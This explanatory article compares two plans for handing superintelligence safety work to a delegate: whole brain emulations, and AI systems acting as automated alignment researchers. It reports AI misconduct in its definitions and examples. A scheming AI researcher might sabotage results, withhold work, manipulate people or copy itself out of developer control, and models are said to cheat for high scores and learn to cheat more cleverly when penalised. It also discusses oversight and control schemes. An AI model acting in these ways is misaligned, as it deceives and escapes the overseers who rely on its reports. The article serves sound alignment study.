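# Emulated humans and AI alignment researchers: two plans for delegating the problem of superintelligence

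## Emulated humans, AI systems and the job both were proposed for

Humans may not work out in time how to build an AI system far more capable than any human without losing control of it. Whole brain emulation and automated alignment research are two proposed ways of getting help with this problem. Around 2010, several researchers suggested first creating digital copies of human minds, which could think much faster than living scientists and might work out a safe design before anyone built a dangerous one. Since 2022, AI developers and researchers have proposed AI systems of roughly human ability for the same role. Under either plan, humans concentrate on producing a researcher that can solve the problem, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. That researcher, emulated or artificial, is the *delegate*.

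### Terms

A *whole brain emulation*, or emulation for short, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. An emulation of a physicist would remember her students and could continue writing her half-finished paper. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes what is needed to make one: a finely detailed scan of the brain's structure, a way to turn the scan into a software model, and a computer large enough to run it. The builders would need a nearly complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is.

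This depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that there is a level between single atoms and the whole brain below which finer detail doesn't affect behaviour. If no such level exists, they write, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their study, most participants placed the level between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside neurons. They thought reaching it would take scans with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

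Emulation is a stricter notion than simulation. Take a system with a state x, which changes under a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which produces outputs O through a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F and f are also the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings do. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original person might well have done.

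The distinction affects how far each can be trusted. A chatbot that imitates a scientist's prose is at best a simulation of her, and even if it closely matches everything she has written, it may act differently from her in an untested situation. There is reason to expect an emulation to match her in new situations too, because the same machinery produces its behaviour and hers.

*De novo AI* is AI that engineers design or train without copying a particular brain. Every AI system in use today, including ChatGPT, is de novo. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's working principles but is also de novo because it doesn't copy any one person, although research on emulation could help to produce it.

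A *superintelligence* is a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including mathematics, engineering, persuasion and military planning. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked for training methods that stop a language model from giving in to a user's false belief. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates experiments of this kind from conceptual research, which tries to establish what it would mean for a system to be aligned and how to measure that. His other type is the engineering work of making one particular system better aligned, for instance by auditing its training data.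 Conceptual research is much harder to hand over to a machine with any confidence, because its arguments, unlike most experiments, often don't yield a number that others can check.

*Scheming* is covertly and strategically pursuing a goal hidden from the developers. Suppose that a company asks an AI system to search its successor for flaws. The system is scheming if it finds a flaw that would serve its own ends and leaves it out of the report, but not if it misses the flaw through incompetence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith writes that a scheming AI researcher might sabotage its results, withhold good work it could have done, manipulate the people around it, or copy itself out of the developer's control. The term comes from the literature on AI, but an emulated human with a grievance could do all of these things too.

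### The shared argument

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made the argument for emulations in 2011. Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, made it for AI systems in 2022, and Carlsmith developed it at greater length in 2025. The three versions are worded differently but follow the same steps.

1. Making superintelligence safe may take more work than humans can do before someone builds it.
2. Developers can copy a human-level mind that runs on computers, and can speed it up, so that the work gets done sooner. *This step rests on speed.*
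3. Such a mind is easier to make safe than a superintelligence. *This step rests on trust.*
4. So developers should create that mind first and give it the work. *This step rests on checking, because somebody has to tell sound results from unsound ones.*

The opening premise is that human researchers may not solve the problem in time. Carlsmith's main worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans. Leike adds in *alignment mvp* (2022) that humans might be unable to find a once-and-for-all solution however much time they had. The standard method of training a model to behave well, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also has a technical limit. People rate the model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only as far as people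 can judge the answers, and OpenAI concedes in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they will not reliably be able to do so for systems much smarter than themselves.

Carlsmith says the premise could be false if the problem turns out to be easy, superintelligence is a long way off, or governments and companies hold development back for long enough. Humans could then do the work themselves. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these possibilities, and the case for delegation is only as strong as that judgement.

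Copying and faster hardware can both speed up research. Copying lets many researchers work side by side, which helps when a problem divides into parts. Faster hardware makes each researcher think more quickly, which helps even when each idea depends on the one before it. Neither requires a mind cleverer than a good human scientist. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), counted both among the advantages of any digital mind. Leike later listed the same two advantages for AI systems.

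On the question of trust, Carlsmith comes close to proving that humans lose nothing in principle by first building an *alignment MVP* instead of building a safe superintelligence alone. He takes the term from Leike (MVP stands for minimum viable product) and uses it to mean AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if humans can build the superintelligence alone, they can also build the MVP and then finish the job with its help. The converse doesn't hold, because humans might be able to build the MVP but nothing beyond it without help.

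This result is limited because a safe researcher could be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence and still be too hard for humans, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The plan depends on the researcher being much easier to build. Carlsmith believes it is, but he grants that people can dispute this. Comparing what is possible also gives little indication of whether there will be time for both stages.

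Leike argues that evaluation is often easier than generation. He finds it much easier to see whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, so he asks what the best of a million machine-written ideas might look like. He adds that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they could not adopt one from a human colleague either. A commenter on the Alignment Forum link post *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting whatever looks promising to a human reviewer undermines the review. This is a strong objection to choosing from a million ideas, because the larger the pool, the more likely it is that the idea that looks best only looks good.

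Trusting an author and checking their work can partly substitute for each other. A team that can verify a mathematical proof line by line hardly needs to care who wrote it. But if the team is judging a long argument about what an AI system's goals will become, and no experiment can settle the matter, it has to rely on its opinion of the author. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, and he expects most real evaluation to mix the two.

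### Where the delegate's values come from

The plans differ most over trust. An emulated person is supposed to have human values because copying preserves them along with memories and skills. "They have our values," Salamon said of emulations in the 2011 talk, and she called them a relatively known quantity compared with AI. Carlsmith likewise says that enhanced human labour, which he takes to include emulation, might come with human-like values by default, while building an AI researcher plausibly requires at least some success in learning how to give a machine such values.

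A project that trusted this would choose its delegate much as an employer does. Salamon pointed out in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that existing psychology would apply to emulations, so people could start planning how to select candidates before the technology existed.

Emulations would inherit human values "by default" only under certain conditions. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, records his doubts that copying a person's values might take a more faithful emulation than copying their economic usefulness, and that humans are often not very nice anyway. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also wrote that a cruder technique would likely come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". Shulman (2012) treated the good character of early emulations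 as something to hope for, writing in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, loyal and humane. The claim that emulations would inherit human values is therefore a prediction about a technology that nobody has, and it applies only to accurate copies of well-chosen people.

An AI system has no human original whose values it could inherit, so its developers have to train it towards acceptable values and then check whether the training worked. OpenAI's 2023 plan had three parts: a training method that still works on tasks too difficult for people to evaluate, an automated search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and a stress test in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their techniques detect the misalignment. The stress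 test, which has no obvious counterpart in hiring a human, is included because a trained system can pass ordinary tests and still have the wrong aims.

Recent experience gives some support to that worry. Christiano (2026), a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He said that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

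AI systems have some advantages over emulations. Bostrom noted that designers could in principle build an AI system they understand, and that people would have little idea how a modified emulation would behave. The more important advantage today is a practical one, which is that trained AI systems exist and researchers can run experiments on them.

### From 2008 to 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap in October 2008. The roadmap covered feasibility and left social consequences aside, but others soon took up the question of safety. In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of workshop participants thought that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Salamon and Shulman presented their case at the AGI-11 conference in 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI,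 2014), where both had worked, released the recording three years later. Bostrom was more guarded in his book, also from 2014. He thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first step to machine intelligence, but he left the overall effect unclear because a *second transition*, from emulations to de novo superintelligence, would still follow. In 2022, Leike proposed giving the research directly to AI systems. OpenAI made that company policy in July 2023 with its Superalignment programme, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The programme aimed to solve the core technical problem within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. By April 2026 there were working prototypes for narrow tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's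 supervision. On a scale where 0 means no improvement on the weak supervisor and 1 means matching a student trained on correct answers, the agents reached 0.97, against 0.23 for two human researchers, though one of the agents' best methods gave no clear gain when the team tried it at production scale. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, observed that proposing the research directions was the only meaningful part left to humans in that study. In August, Chen and colleagues reported that similar agents had reduced ten kinds of alignment failure in small models, and that the agents did no better when they started from experienced researchers' ideas. Humans had still chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and as late as October 2026 Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, knew of no disclosed AI system that sets its own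 research agenda or designs its own successors.

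## The case for emulating humans before building superintelligence

In 2011, Salamon and Shulman asked whether creating human emulations before advanced AI would raise or lower the chance of a good outcome. They compared two situations, neither of which could last. In one, biological humans carry on until somebody builds advanced AI. In the other, humans create emulations first, and somebody still builds advanced AI later. Both eventually lead to human extinction, totalitarian rule, or a controlled or uncontrolled *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Because the argument compares these two paths, it does not require a world of emulations to be safe.

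### Why emulations might help, and why their world would not last

Emulations are useful because they can do research faster than humans, but this also makes a world with emulations unstable. If human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated researchers can design it sooner, so that world moves on to de novo AI unless something permanently stops the research.

Salamon expected rapid change for other reasons too. She compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that nobody can easily improve one part of it. Researchers could still try small biological changes or different kinds of education on copies of a person, then copy the most successful version onto all available hardware. A clan of copies of one person might take power through economic strength or hacking. Competition could also weaken human values if employers learned to engineer job skills without the psychology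 that normally comes with them.

Salamon weighed this against the familiarity of human minds, which would let people prepare much of the safety infrastructure, as well as select candidates, before the first emulation ran. Emulation would also allow tests that are impossible with biological people. An employer can surprise a candidate once to see how she behaves under pressure, but she will remember it. Researchers could save an emulation's state, put her through a trial, then restore the saved state and try something else on a person with no memory of the first trial. After enough repetitions, they might place her in a narrow role where they could predict her conduct. Salamon illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and called it "sort of a dystopic vision". She accepted that moral objections might prevent it. A dictator could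 use the same method to keep people's goals the way he wanted them.

Some of the expected benefits don't need such tight control. Emulations might live indefinitely, which could make them more careful about the distant future, and they would already have lived through one radical technological change. Computers keep getting faster while biological researchers' thinking doesn't, so dangerous AI gets easier to build and harder for them to keep track of. Emulations would speed up along with the hardware, and the AI programs they experimented with would seem to them to run more slowly. A project that reached emulation ahead of its rivals could also turn its lead into far more thinking time. In Salamon's example, four calendar years become 4,000 years of thought.

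This last group of benefits depends on who has the emulations, because the fast thinking that helps a careful team supervise its experiments also helps a reckless team finish its AI sooner. Salamon concluded only that the odds were "probably better" with emulation, and that speeding up the research was at least worth investigating.

### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom made a fuller comparison in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He thought emulations might make the first transition, to human-level machine intelligence, safer for the reasons already given, but he doubted that they would reliably inherit good values or stay predictable once modified. *Superintelligence 27* adds another possible benefit, a slower *take-off* (the passage from roughly human ability to something far beyond it). Emulations might use hardware so inefficiently that they had little room for sudden growth,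 and at first they would be faster and more numerous than humans but not much cleverer. Bostrom was unsure that the take-off would be slower. He also saw a drawback if it was, because rivals would have time to catch up and the world could end up with several competing powers.

The second transition, to de novo AI, would follow because AI is probably more powerful than emulation in the long run. According to *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017), the structure of the human brain limits how much an emulation can be improved, while AI has no such limit. Humanity would therefore face the dangerous transition to AI either way, but if emulation came first, it would also face the emulation transition.

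Bostrom thought emulations could make the second step, building AI, safer. It should be less explosive, since the new AI would enter a world that already had many fast digital minds. The gap in ability between the AI and those trying to control it would be smaller, which would probably make control easier. Emulations smarter than humans would bring some of the benefits of any other increase in human intelligence. The group leading in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference.

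An invented example shows how large these benefits have to be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if de novo AI comes first. Suppose also that the emulation transition has a risk of 15%, and that the later AI transition, with emulations doing the safety work, has a risk of 30%. The world faces the later risk only if it survives the earlier one, so the total is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405, or 40.5%.

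Emulation first is slightly worse here, even though each of its two transitions is safer than the single one it replaces. More generally, let *a* be the risk when AI comes first, *e* the risk of the emulation transition, and *r* the risk of the later AI transition. Emulation first is the safer order only if

r < (a − e) / (1 − e).

With *a* at 40% and *e* at 15%, the emulated researchers have to bring *r* below about 29.4%. If they halve the original risk, to 20%, the total falls to 32% and emulation first is clearly better. A safer first step, with *e* at 5%, would raise the threshold to about 36.8%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but the formula identifies the estimates that people who disagree about the order need to debate.

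Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation are consistent with this account. The case is stronger for someone who doubts that humans can solve the control problem themselves, which means a high *a*, or who worries less about a second transition, about several competing powers, or about emulation research accidentally producing brain-like AI. It is also stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, presumably because a modest push could then change which came first. The last condition is that the person wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a separate reason to hurry, because many of them will die without the medicine that advanced technology might bring.

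### Eth's argument for emulation first

Eth reads Bostrom as leaning towards building de novo AI first, and disagrees with him. In the formula's terms, Eth argues that *e* is small and that *r* is well below *a*.

Eth argues that *e* is small partly because safe emulation requires solving fewer problems than safe de novo AI. For de novo AI, researchers must find out how to give a machine any chosen values, and must also specify human values in a form it can use. A correctly built emulation of a decent person would generally be safe without either. Minor errors might not matter much, because brains tolerate small disturbances, and Eth, like Salamon, expects existing psychology to help with screening. He also thinks a bad emulation would do less damage than a bad AI system, since the world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence and none has taken it over.

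The comparison is weaker than it looks, because none of those people could copy themselves or think a thousand times faster. Salamon had already described how a clan of copies might take power. Eth's better point is that brains are so messy that an emulation would probably improve itself more slowly than an AI system could, leaving people more time to stop it.

For the second transition, Eth imagines uploading unusually intelligent and ethical people to work on the problem. He expects public debate about the first uploads to favour ethical candidates, since most people would rather upload someone more ethical than themselves than someone less so. Emulations could also help with proposals in which AI learns human values from examples and feedback, because they would think fast enough to supply far more of both. Eth argues that if a team this capable couldn't build a safe AI system, biological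 humans would be even less likely to succeed.

That last argument shows that *r* is lower than *a*, but not that it is low enough to make up for the risk of the emulation transition. Eth's conclusion therefore relies heavily on his claim that this first step is relatively safe.

The people best suited to the research may also not be the ones who get copied. Eth draws on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where emulations do nearly all the work. Hanson expects the market to favour profitable workers, who would tend to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. He sees weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better at coordinating. All of these traits would help with AI safety. But Eth recognises that profit might matter more than ethics in deciding whom to copy, and that firms in a more competitive economy might drop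 safeguards they felt they could not afford.

### Spillover into brain-like AI

Even if developing emulation first is safer, someone has to make it happen, and Salamon said she was least certain about this part of the argument. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the study of how neurons process information. She expected computational neuroscience to be the bottleneck and thought more funding could speed it up. But progress in all three fields also speeds up brain-like AI. This is an example of *spillover*, in which research meant for a safer technology helps someone build a more dangerous one sooner.

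Brain-like, or neuromorphic, AI may well be easier to build than an emulation. An emulation needs the details of one person's brain, but neuromorphic AI needs only some general principles, and engineers can fill the gaps with their own methods. *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (Shulman, 2023) gives the example of cortical columns, small repeating units of the brain's outer layer. Understanding the algorithm they run could be enough to build neuromorphic AI long before anyone could emulate a particular person.

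Eth, following Bostrom, considers this the worst of the three outcomes. He draws expected safety against similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as designs become messier and harder to align, and rises again only near a full copy, where human values come with the rest of the brain. A project that stops partway would therefore produce a system that is hard to align and lacks human values.

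The earlier example can include this danger. Suppose emulated researchers would cut the later AI risk to 20%, so that building emulations first has a total risk of 32%. Now suppose a push for emulation has some chance of producing brain-like AI instead, which would carry a risk of 60%. If that chance exceeds about 29%, the push does more harm than good, because the total risk rises above the 40% expected without it.

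Eth proposes funding tools that help emulation more than they help brain-like AI, a dangerous related technology. He suggests nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside a living brain at a scale smaller than a cell. He thinks emulation probably can't be done without them, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses. Brain-like AI could probably be built without that detail. The probes would also help brain-like AI arrive before de novo AI, but Eth expects this effect to matter less. Emulation and brain-like AI rely on similar science and may arrive close together, so a small speedup could change which comes first, whereas the gap between brain-like and de novo AI is likely to be wider.

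The plan depends on a disputed technical claim. Sandberg and Bostrom thought automated scanning of preserved brains and laboratory experiments on neurons could together supply the necessary information. If they were right, the probes are not the bottleneck Eth thinks they are.

### Is emulation research harmful in itself?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent post on the forum LessWrong, extends the worry about spillover to almost any project that aims at a human emulation. The author still thinks that a true emulation, one that behaved like a human even over long periods, would be a largely aligned AI and would probably be worth the risk, given the danger from other AI.

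Before researchers can emulate a whole person, they will produce *partial brain emulations*, which capture some of what makes a brain powerful without capturing a person. Even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. If these partial results are weak, the project is still far from its goal, but if they are powerful, AI developers can take them and train them for other purposes. On this view, solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but solving 5% to 95% of it would be quite bad, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

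The author considers several ways around the problem. A project could use machine learning to fill in what neuroscientists don't yet understand, but this would weaken the main reason for trusting an emulation. The result might match a person for 30 seconds and then drift as its artificial learning rules took over. A project could keep its work secret, but the work would take many people many years, and the author doubts it would stay secret. Or a project could copy a brain without understanding any of it. The author thinks this would fail in practice, and that anyone who could copy a whole brain could already have copied a useful piece of one.

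The post allows for exceptions. *Connectomics*, the mapping of which neurons connect to which, might do more good than harm if nobody uses it to work out how the brain learns. Emulating only the brain's electrical activity might be both easy and useful. If another group has already discovered the dangerous algorithms, there is little left for an emulation project to leak, so trying to finish first could make sense. Partial emulations might also be harder to exploit than the author expects. The author admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience and says the opinions are recent.

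One commenter defends connectomics but agrees that a project to emulate a whole human would be dangerous along the way. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that thousands of studies already describe, and that a wiring map reveals little about how learning happens because it is a snapshot. In his view, a map could reveal much more about the separate parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as compassion. These parts consist of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Scientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, and a map would help them choose which to study first. Knowing how humans come to care about one another might then help researchers design an AI system that cares about others.

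Another commenter proposes emulating flies first, then mice and small primates. The commenter argues that ordinary scientists could test each emulation against the real animal, so progress would be much easier to judge than in AI alignment, and that an emulated mouse would not turn into a superintelligence. The author replies that even if the emulated mouse were harmless, somebody else could enlarge its cortex and train it into something dangerous.

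The same commenter argues that leaks hardly matter, since AI companies are already increasing capabilities without neuroscience. The author replies that the emulation plan assumes a human brain can do something important that existing AI systems can't. If so, a successful project must eventually put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could use it. If AI systems already have the ability, the only remaining reason to use an emulation as a researcher is the hope that it would be more trustworthy.

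How much damage a project does still depends on how far it gets. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo also posted on LessWrong, includes an estimate that $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This is consistent with the critic's post, because research that achieves little also leaks little, and the critic's argument is mainly about projects that come close to working. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the more cautious option of holding off on the underlying research until people have a clearer idea whether uploading is desirable. That would mean giving up a lot, since neuroscience and imaging have many other uses.

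### What researchers can emulate today

No laboratory is close to emulating a human, and even the simplest animals have proved difficult. The details below come from the 2026 memo, which is based mainly on the *State of Brain Emulation* report of 2025.

| Brain | Wiring map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Complete for nearly forty years | Basic movement, with fixed connections and no learning; does not copy an individual worm |
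| Fruit fly | Complete since 2024 | Promising results for particular circuits, but not for the whole animal |
| Mouse | No complete map | No validated whole-brain emulation |
| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex mapped | 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of real speed; not a copy of a person |

The most telling case is the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have known their connections for decades but still cannot reproduce the animal faithfully. A wiring map doesn't show how the cells respond and change.

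Even mapping a human brain would be a huge job. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, the map would take up about 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. Electron microscopes can capture enough detail, but technicians must first cut the brain into tens of millions of slices about 30 nanometres thick. At present speeds, one microscope would take about 190,000 years to scan them, and the whole job would cost about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy would be cheaper. It uses a gel to swell the tissue to between 16 and 24 times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can distinguish the synapses. If engineers combined the best existing sample preparation with much faster optics, the job might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion.

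Software must then turn the images into a map, and people have to correct its mistakes. For the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Better software is quickly reducing this time, so the physical work of preparing and scanning tissue will probably remain an obstacle for longer.

The rules that neurons follow are harder still to work out. Scientists understand reasonably well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and days, which is how a brain learns. The methods that can show individual synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to watch a synapse change. Most simulations avoid the problem by keeping the connections fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly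 for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a new memory, let alone spend a year on a research problem.

Brain emulation receives little funding compared with AI. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on it, and the memo puts their annual budget in the low tens of millions of dollars. In an article released with the 2025 report, Max Schons guessed that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human emulation might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He thought the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The memo's author believes that even this forecast is for a generic brain with frozen connections, not a particular person who can learn. The same author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so at current funding it would almost certainly arrive before human emulation.

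An early emulation would also be expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a central estimate of 20,000 high-end AI chips per emulation, or about $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The author wrote the memo with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a note in it says that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed cost calculations, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The conclusion that emulation will arrive late is more secure, because it rests on gaps in the science rather than on any one cost estimate.

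### Using AI to build emulations

The remaining version of the plan doesn't require emulation to come before all advanced AI. Developers would build AI capable enough to speed up emulation research, avoid building anything much more powerful, and have the emulations work on making superintelligence safe. Salamon suggested in 2011 that a partially controlled AI system might build emulations, which would then build more sophisticated AI. Shulman wrote in 2023 that advanced AI could develop emulation quickly, and that this seemed relatively promising to try with early human-level systems.

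This order avoids some of the earlier problems. AI could take over much of the analysis that now needs expert labour, and spillover matters less once human-level AI already exists. It still can't do everything at the speed of software. The memo's author assumes that AI makes the thinking nearly free and estimates how long the laboratory work would take:

- Finding and testing the rules that neurons follow would take 3 to 12 months, as each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
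- Emulating a mouse and checking it against real behaviour would take 2 to 4 months.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months, even with thousands of microscopes working at once.

Most of this has to happen in sequence. The author gives six months as a very optimistic total and thinks more than a year is realistic. A careful project would take longer, since the scan destroys the brain and researchers might want to test a monkey before a person.

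During that year somebody would have to stop AI from advancing rapidly. Carlsmith lists AI-assisted emulation among the main alternatives to automating alignment research because it is the only form of enhanced human labour he knows of that isn't limited by the speed of biology. He expects it to need less delay than a long global pause, but thinks most versions would still need a significant delay. He therefore thinks it unwise to rely on emulation, although he supports careful work towards enhanced human labour, including using AI to help develop it.

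The memo's author tries to calculate whether funding emulation today would help. Suppose governments agree to a moratorium on more powerful AI, that emulations then take 12 months to build, and that $100 million spent now would bring them forward by 0.3 months. The money makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses within that short gap, after the faster project has finished and before the slower one would have. If the moratorium has a constant chance of collapsing each month, the probability of this is greatest when the expected length of the moratorium equals the building time. Even then it is only

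0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

The calculation uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if they are, a 10% chance that politics would allow the moratorium. If having emulations in time lowered the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the $100 million would reduce the overall risk by about three in a million. The two 10% figures are guesses, and someone who thought a moratorium likely would get a much higher value. The calculation also concerns money spent before human-level AI exists, so it is little help in deciding whether people should use AI to build emulations once they have the AI and the time.

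At that point the choice would depend on what people could safely ask the AI to do. An AI that could work out the missing neuroscience in a year could probably also do a good deal of alignment research directly, so emulation would be the better use of it only if people found the results easier to trust. They might, because scientists can compare an emulated mouse with a living one, whereas nobody has an aligned superintelligence to compare a theory with. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses partial deference, in which people rely on AI for some tasks that are hard to check and do the relevant work themselves in other areas. An emulation project could divide its labour in this way. But the mouse comparison is most informative about behaviour over minutes or days, while a human delegate would have to remain herself through years of research, and the memo describes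 long-term behaviour as particularly hard to validate.

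## How current plans hand alignment research to AI systems

Paul Christiano's work connects the emulation plan of 2011 with today's plans to use AI systems as alignment researchers. His first proposal included an emulated person only as part of a definition, and his later proposals replaced that person with a trained model.

### From an emulated thinker to a trained imitator

*Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's name for giving an AI system a way to work out good values instead of a list of them. Christiano tried to make the idea exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains it, the proposal specifies a mathematical model of one person's brain and an imaginary environment in which that person could spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI system's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that scores every possible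 outcome) the person would settle on.

A superintelligent system could act on its best estimate of what the person would conclude, without running the emulation. Christiano's goal would still be precisely defined, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is precisely defined although nobody can count them. People facing an urgent danger could therefore leave the hardest philosophy to somebody with no deadline, much as Salamon hoped to leave the technical work to emulations.

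Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The outcome could depend heavily on details that look technical. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a modeller might leave hunger out. But the capacity for hunger is also part of why people sympathise with others who suffer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every such choice contains a hidden moral decision, as do the choices of whose brain to use and how long to run it. It also raises the concern that the process might produce a slightly wrong utility function, and that a system optimising hard for it could create a very different world from the one the right function would favour. A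 true emulation would avoid some of these problems because it would copy hunger along with everything else, but somebody would still have to choose the person, the surroundings and the time limit.

Even with a perfect definition of the goal, developers would still have to make an AI system pursue it. Christiano's later work, which was about training, starts from a person who can put questions to copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. If he cannot prove a conjecture, he might notice that three smaller results would be enough and ask a different copy to prove each one. Those copies can divide up their own tasks in the same way. If everyone works for one day and consults ten others, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years of work.

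Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training one model to approximate a team like this. They called the method *iterated amplification* and intended it for tasks that no single person could perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. The training repeats four steps:

1. A human expert receives a question, divides it into subquestions and gives these to copies of the current model.
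2. The expert combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The researchers train the model to give that final answer directly.
4. The expert takes another question, now with the help of slightly better copies.

At first the model answers at random, so the expert can answer only questions simple enough to handle unaided. Once the model has learned those answers, the expert can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns from those answers too. A second model learns to imitate how the expert divides questions and combines answers, so the expert doesn't have to be present for every example.

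Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computing problems. In one, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 links. It learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program, not a person, divided the questions, and the team acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real-world problems. This limitation matters for alignment research because many of its problems might not divide neatly.

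### What imitation loses

The main reason to trust an emulation is that it shares its machinery with the original person, and iterated amplification lacks this assurance. According to Christiano and colleagues, the finished model may solve a task in a completely different way from the expert who trained it. They think this flexibility is important because solving a problem in independent pieces is often inefficient. But it makes the model at best a simulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, of the team it stands for.

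Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, examined this loss in a critique that MIRI published with Christiano's replies. He agreed that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as the person, but training a system to earn a high score gives no such assurance. Developers who ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can easily check that it does, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not add a hidden function like this, so developers would not need to look for one.

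How much safety an inexact copy keeps depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would largely trust a model he knew to be exactly like Christiano but 5 IQ points less intelligent, but not one that merely passed for human in conversation, because it could have any fault people cannot notice. Exact imitation is also hard. Imitating a great Go player so well that scholars could not tell the difference is harder than beating him. Yudkowsky concludes that a system able to imitate a human exactly would already be a superintelligence, so developers would need that dangerous system before they could build the safe researcher.

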